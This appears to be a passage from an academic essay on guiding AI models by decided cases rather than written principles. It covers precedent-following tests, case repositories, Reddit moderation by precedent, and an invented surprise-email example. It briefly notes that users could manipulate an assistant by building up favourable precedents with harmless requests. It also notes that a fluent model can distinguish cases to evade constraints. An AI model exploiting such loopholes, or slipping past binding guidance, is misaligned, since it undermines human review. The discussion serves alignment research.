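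A model's distinction may rely on real cases, state the facts accurately and be persuasive, but this doesn't show that precedent constrains the model. A constrained decision-maker sometimes reaches a result that it would otherwise have rejected. Two cases always differ in some way, and a model that is good at distinguishing can find a difference and make it sound important. If anything, this skill makes precedents easier to get around.

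In the three-turn debates, the same model distinguishes the plaintiff's precedent in the second turn and the defendant's in the third. An advocate needs this ability to argue for either side. The study didn't measure whether the two distinctions were equally persuasive, but we can't infer from either one how the model would decide the case as a judge.

We can use the stopping rates to estimate how strongly an argument's existence suggests that a precedent fits, if we assume that a model always produces an argument when a precedent supports one. GPT-4o mini also produced an argument in every problem where no precedent supported one, so an argument from it is no evidence that a precedent fits. In the same test, GPT-4o produced an argument in only 13.3% of such problems. An argument from it therefore multiplies the odds that a precedent fits by 1/0.133, or 7.5. If half of all problems have a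 fitting precedent, the probability rises from 50% to 88%. In the later experiment GPT-4o never stopped, so its arguments there were no evidence either. A reader can't tell from a single argument whether the model would have stopped if no precedent fit, because the text looks much the same either way.

We can't learn anything from a model's claim that a precedent is distinguishable unless we know how often it makes that claim about precedents that govern. The trade secrets experiments don't measure this, because they pose each problem separately and never require the model to be consistent with an earlier answer.

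A test could use the stolen painting. First, the model decides that a recipient may keep the painting because she has used it as security for a loan. We then give it that decision as a binding precedent, together with a new dispute in which the recipient has also borrowed against a painting. This time she is a rich art dealer and the beneficiary is an orphan. Neither fact affects who owns the painting, but the model may well favor the orphan, and a fluent model could easily write a paragraph explaining why commercial dealers are different.

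We should also give the model the dealer's case without the earlier decision and compare the results. Suppose it lets the dealer keep the painting in 30 runs out of 100 without the precedent and 32 out of 100 with it. The precedent then had almost no effect, even if all 32 opinions cite it. If the number rises to 90, the effect is large. We should choose cases in which the model usually decides against the dealer without the precedent, because a model that already favours the dealer would appear to follow the precedent even if it ignored the decision.

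A model could pass this test by following every precedent, so some of the disputes need to differ from the precedent in a way that matters. For instance, a third recipient might still have all the money she borrowed, which gives a court a good reason to distinguish her case. We want the model to let the dealer keep her painting but order this recipient to return hers.

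## Guiding AI systems by decided cases

Developers usually write down how they want a language model to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its a model specification. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) explains how Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles in training. The model gives two answers to the same request, and another model picks the one that better fits the principles. Training then makes the first model more likely to give answers like the one picked.

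A written principle can leave a lot open to interpretation. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. It behaved fairly well, but the researchers warned that they had left the AI to work out what the phrase meant, presumably from the text it was trained on. Judges have the same trouble with broadly worded statutes and look at decided cases to see what the words require. Several groups of researchers have tried giving AI systems cases for the same purpose.

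### Collecting the cases

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to build a collection of cases for an AI system and tried it on requests for legal advice. OpenAI funded the work.

1. They collected 33 questions to start with, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask about legal problems. In one, the owner of a mobile game company sells its users' data, shows them advertisements, and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
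2. They showed the questions to 20 legal experts in six online workshops, along with five types of reply: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice that cites laws, and a follow-up question. The experts said which types they would accept and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, it mattered whether children played the games and which states the company operated in.
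3. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question by changing one of these facts. In one version the game company's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect their own, and in a third they also share it with the company.
4. Paid members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of reply would be, and correct any invented cases that don't make sense.

A finished entry contains a question and a judgment about which replies are appropriate. The experts' list serves much the same purpose as the dimensions in HYPO, because it specifies in advance which differences between cases matter. But the public ratings don't include reasons, so a reader has to infer the reasons by comparing versions of the same question.

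This works best if each fact has the same effect in every setting. People might accept specific advice for a company with young players, and also for one whose advertisers share data, but want a refusal if both were true. Changing one fact at a time would not reveal this. The experts named five facts for the game company. With three versions of each, changing one fact at a time gives 15 variants, but there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations for this one question out of 33.

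Feng and colleagues did not test whether a model behaves better with such a collection. Caputo, who first wrote his essay in spring 2024, reports that nobody had yet used the method to train a model.

### Moderating Reddit by precedent

Two members of the same team, Chen and Zhang (2025), did test a simpler use of past decisions. *Case Law Grounding*, which first circulated in 2023, compared decisions based on earlier cases with decisions based on written rules. One task was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a Reddit comment, and the answer counted as correct was what the forum's moderators had done. The other was to rate the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5, where the correct answer was the average rating given by people with a similar experience of toxic posts.

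For each new comment or post, a program found the 15 past cases closest to it in meaning. A person or a language model then marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The most common decision among the precedents became the decision in the new case. If decisions tied, the closest precedent among them determined the result. In the comparison group, people and models worked from the forum's published rules or from rating guidelines.

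| Group whose decisions were the target | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had also been the target of toxic posts | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

*Gain in accuracy from using past decisions instead of written rules, in percentage points*

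These are large gains, but the human experiment was small. Each participant judged ten cases, and the result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single set of ten comments. A common correction for running five tests lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.01. Three of the language model's gains meet this stricter threshold, and a fourth just misses it (p = 0.011). One of the human results is at the threshold (p = 0.010), and the others don't meet it.

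It is also unsurprising that past decisions predict further decisions by the same moderators. A forum may ban low-quality comments without defining "low-quality", but fifteen earlier decisions give a good idea of where the moderators draw the line. So the experiment is good evidence that cases can convey a group's unwritten habits. It doesn't test whether those habits are good, because the moderators' mistakes also count as right answers.

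The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour in personal quarrels. Chen and Zhang suspect, without enough data to be sure, that cases helped less there because the moderators tolerate a lot of doubtful material.

Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own verdicts after they had looked through the past cases. In four groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. Accuracy improved significantly only when the chosen precedents determined the outcome. On r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, people did significantly better than the rules group only when they were free to ignore the precedents.

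Some participants must therefore have chosen precedents that pointed one way and then given the opposite verdict, since otherwise the two methods would have been equally accurate. This resembles a judge who admits that a precedent applies but doesn't want to follow it. However, the paper compares each method with the rules and doesn't directly test the two methods against each other, so it is weaker evidence for binding precedent than it first appears.

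The precedents were also only weakly binding. Participants could set aside an inconvenient case by marking it as not applicable, without giving a reason or saying which fact made the difference. Chen and Zhang left out written arguments because they take a lot of work. As the number of retrieved cases grew, at least one almost always had the right outcome. Cases with the wrong outcome were presumably often retrieved too, so accuracy depended on which cases people chose.

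### Training on cases and finding factors

More recent work has moved in two directions, one of which is to use cases during training. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about detailed written safety rules before they answer. The new method has a model generate varied safety scenarios and learn from its own reasoning about them, on the theory that examples teach it to handle context better than rules do. A model trained this way may well behave sensibly, but nobody can look up which case it followed when it refuses a request, so the cases work more like a lawyer's education than like precedents.

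The other approach keeps the cases available and uses a language model to read them. The reason model and programs such as CATO need somebody to list the factors in every case beforehand. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) instead has language models pick out the factors in the old cases when a new one arrives, then applies a formal method of argument to those factors. This way nobody has to see the old cases, which is useful if they contain private information.

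In tests on invented credit card applications, the combined system beat the baseline only when the new application had many factors. The paper concludes that language models can reason from cases with a few factors but have trouble as the number grows, and that the formal method helps with these harder cases. This fits the trade secrets experiments, in which models had the legal knowledge but made mistakes in a long procedure.

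### Whether a computer can tell which case is closer

All these systems need a way to decide which old cases are relevant. Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, argued that no computer program of the time could do this. He considered HYPO, the program he was writing about, useful for finding cases and suggesting arguments, like a better legal database. But he denied that it could identify the closest precedent, because that depends on a judgment about values.

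His example is an airline that fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane he thinks is unsafe. Suppose that employers can normally fire people for any reason, but courts have protected workers who refused to commit a crime or who helped the police investigate their employer. They have also allowed employers to fire people for smoking at work or for reporting a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau. The copilot's case has something in common with cases on both sides.

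Sunstein offers two principles that fit all these decisions. Under the first, an employer may never fire somebody for reasonably judging that a course of action is necessary to save lives. Under the second, an employer may always fire somebody for refusing a reasonable, job-related order that doesn't require a crime. The copilot keeps his job only under the first. To choose between them, a court has to ask which would make flying safer and whether copilots would start to ground planes for trivial reasons, and HYPO had no way to answer such questions.

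The argument is convincing as a criticism of HYPO, but most of it applies to people too. A judge who only counts similarities can't choose between the two principles either. Sunstein's answer to whether computers could reason by analogy was "Not yet", and he said that programs might one day propose competing principles and give grounds for preferring one.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, thought that computers would probably never be able to draw analogies in truly novel situations. To compare a baseball with a fox, a program needs more common-sense knowledge than anyone could write down for it. Language models have since acquired much of this knowledge from ordinary text, so the obstacle now looks far smaller.

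A language model can also state both of Sunstein's principles and argue for either, but it may not choose well between them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems cannot yet make the complex value judgments that analogical reasoning requires. This is hard to test because people disagree about the right answers. It would be easier to test whether a model still applies its chosen principle when that principle favours somebody less sympathetic than the copilot.

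Caputo gives a more constructive answer to Sunstein's problem that cases can't show which similarities matter. The proposal is to supply principles along with the cases and let people work on both together. Members of the public first choose principles, such as fairness. A language model then invents situations in which it is unclear what fairness requires, and the public decides them and explains why. If people who started from different principles agree about a case, it becomes a fixed point for the model, much like one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements.

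Caputo also objects to letting experts choose which facts to vary, as Feng and colleagues did, because the experts may overlook what matters to everyone else. He says he has since begun working with their team. He would rather have a model explore the possibilities and let the relevant similarities emerge from people's decisions. This would probably catch some facts that lawyers miss. But a model can't vary everything, and Watanabe's theorem applies to models as well as lawyers. If the model varies the age of the game company's users but never their income, nobody will find out whether income matters. The choice of facts will then depend on the model's training instead of the experts' judgment, and it will be harder to see.

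### Written principles or decided cases

Written principles are easy to change. A company that wants its assistant to be more careful with medical questions can revise a sentence and retrain the model without asking thousands of people to judge new examples. Principles are also short enough for the public to read and criticise, and they offer some guidance in situations nobody has thought of. Their weakness is that people can agree on the words while expecting different behaviour. One person who votes for "fairness" may want the assistant to treat all users alike, while another may want it to give more help to those who need it most.

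Cases make such disagreements visible early, because people have to say what the assistant should do for a particular user. The Reddit experiment suggests that cases can also pass on standards that nobody has managed to write down. But in situations the cases don't cover, the assistant needs to know which similarities count. Cases also preserve old mistakes. If a forum's moderators used to remove every joke about a politician, an assistant that learns from their decisions will keep removing those jokes until somebody notices.

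Neither approach settles whose views count. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked about a thousand people for principles and ended up with 75, chosen by majority. People in the minority had to accept principles they had voted against. Taking the most common decision among past cases has the same effect. Chen and Zhang avoid part of the problem by giving each community its own precedents, but this doesn't help members who disagree with their moderators. Caputo would add higher-ranking principles that protect minorities, as a constitution does, but somebody would have to write those principles.

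Kolt and colleagues think the law can provide some of the answers. They use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. An assistant that helps sell a product, for example, should avoid fraud just as a human salesperson must. Laws in a democracy come from a public process that people can influence, unlike a company's internal policy. But Kolt and colleagues present the law as a minimum, and many of the things people ask an assistant to do are legal.

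Most of these writers want both principles and cases. Chen and Zhang say that the two suit different problems and should work together, though their experiment tested each separately. Anyone who combines them has to say which takes priority when they conflict. The same question arises if a company puts worked examples in its written principles. If the examples are binding, the assistant needs a good reason to treat a similar request differently, but if they only illustrate the principles, it can ignore an example whenever it thinks the principle requires something else.

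### The father's birthday lunch

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Emma is organising a surprise lunch for her father's sixtieth birthday. She asks an AI assistant to write him an email in the name of his old boss, inviting him to a restaurant where the family will be waiting. The boss knows nothing about it.

The assistant has two stored decisions. In one, it wrote a text telling a woman that dinner would be just her and her sister, when all her friends were waiting with a cake. In the other, it refused to write a joke email in a landlord's name telling a flatmate that he could no longer keep cheese in the kitchen. The user had planned to admit the joke that evening.

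| Fact | Favours | Sister's dinner | Landlord's email | Father's lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient will be glad when the truth comes out | writing | yes | no | yes |
| The truth will come out the same day | writing | yes | yes | yes |
| The message is untrue | refusing | yes | yes | yes |
| It uses the name of someone who hasn't agreed | refusing | no | yes | yes |
| Decision | | wrote it | refused | ? |

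Under the method that Chen and Zhang tested, the assistant could mark both decisions as precedents, giving each side one vote, and the case closest in meaning would break the tie. The request might be closer to the dinner because both involve a celebration, or to the landlord's email because both are emails in another person's name. Emma could perhaps change the result by rewording her request, but new wording isn't a good reason for a different answer.

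If the assistant stores only verdicts and applies the result model, neither decision binds it, so it can write the email or refuse. The dinner didn't involve anyone else's name, and the flatmate had no pleasant surprise to look forward to.

Suppose the system also recorded that it wrote the text because the sister would be glad and refused the email because of the landlord's name. Under the reason model, it can still decide either way, but it has fewer arguments available. It can't agree to write to Emma's father merely because he will learn the truth the same day, since that wasn't enough to justify using the landlord's name. It also can't refuse merely because the message to him is untrue, since the text to the sister was untrue too.

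Suppose the assistant writes the email because Emma's father will be glad, and stores this decision. Two more requests arrive. Ben wants an email in the name of his mother's old boss, asking her to keep a Saturday next month free. The real occasion is a surprise party, and she won't learn the truth for several weeks. To get her father to a surprise lunch, Chloe wants an email in his doctor's name telling him that his test results are back and he should come at once.

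| Design | Ben's request | Chloe's request |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, fixed list of facts | may write or refuse | must write |
| Verdicts with reasons, fixed list of facts | must write | must write |
| Verdicts with reasons, open list of facts | must write unless it can name a new fact against | may refuse because the email will frighten him |

Storing reasons makes the assistant more predictable, because Ben can rely on what it did for Emma. With a fixed list of facts, however, the assistant has to write a cruel email for Chloe, because her request matches Emma's on all four listed facts. An open list avoids this, but unless somebody checks the new facts the assistant relies on, it can also refuse Ben because his party is on a Saturday.

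A general principle could break the tie in Emma's case, but we would have to choose the principle. "Help with a deception if the person deceived will be glad of it" fits both original decisions, and under it the assistant should write her email. "Help with a deception unless someone affected would object" also fits them, if we assume the landlord would have objected. Under this principle the assistant should probably refuse, because the old boss may not want strangers writing emails in his name. This is the copilot's problem again, and more stored decisions of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

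### Who may distinguish and who may overrule

The assistant must be able to distinguish cases, or it would have to write Chloe's email. But it should have to name the fact that makes the difference and explain why it matters. A person can check a reason like "The email will frighten him", and the assistant can apply it again. If the assistant later helps someone send an equally frightening email for a different party, we can ask what changed. If it had only said that the old case didn't apply, we would have nothing to compare.

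It is less clear that each new decision should bind later ones. Courts decide relatively few cases, with lawyers on both sides who point out the consequences. A popular assistant may answer millions of requests a day, usually after hearing only from the person making the request. Nobody spoke for the old boss when Emma asked for her email. If her case becomes binding at once, users who want to use other people's names can start with harmless requests and build up favourable precedents. Two copies of the assistant might also decide similar requests differently at the same moment, which would leave contradictory precedents in the collection.

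It would be better to store new decisions as provisional. The assistant could consult them but would have to follow them only after people had reviewed them. Reviewers wouldn't need to check every decision, and could start with those that rank two facts for the first time, such as Emma's, which puts a pleasant surprise above the use of a borrowed name. They could also narrow the stated reason before approving it, perhaps to cases where the recipient will be glad and also learns the truth the same day. The approved decision would then no longer settle Ben's request.

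The power to overrule should stay with people. An assistant that could discard any precedent it thought mistaken would follow the collection only when it already agreed. People should also decide whether to narrow an old decision so that it covers fewer cases, since repeated narrowing can remove most of a precedent's force. If the assistant thinks the landlord's case was wrongly decided, it can say so in a note to the reviewers and still refuse the next joke email like it. The reviewers should also have to give reasons for overruling a decision, because users may have come to rely on it.

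Feng and colleagues suggest adding new requests without a close precedent to the collection for experts and the public to judge. That is sensible for the long run, but Emma needs an answer before the lunch. Unlike a court, the assistant can ask her for another fact. If she gets the boss's permission, using his name is no longer a problem. Her case then matches the sister's dinner on all four questions in the table, and the assistant should write the email. If she can't reach him, the assistant can offer to write an invitation in her own name.

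That will leave few requests where the precedents conflict and no question or compromise helps. In those, the harm a mistake could do should determine whether the assistant or a person decides. If the assistant gets Emma's email wrong, the worst likely result is an annoyed boss or a spoiled surprise lunch, so it can decide for itself and let somebody review the decision later. If a user wants an email in a doctor's name telling a patient to stop taking his tablets, a person should decide before the assistant sends anything, even if the user says it is for a birthday.
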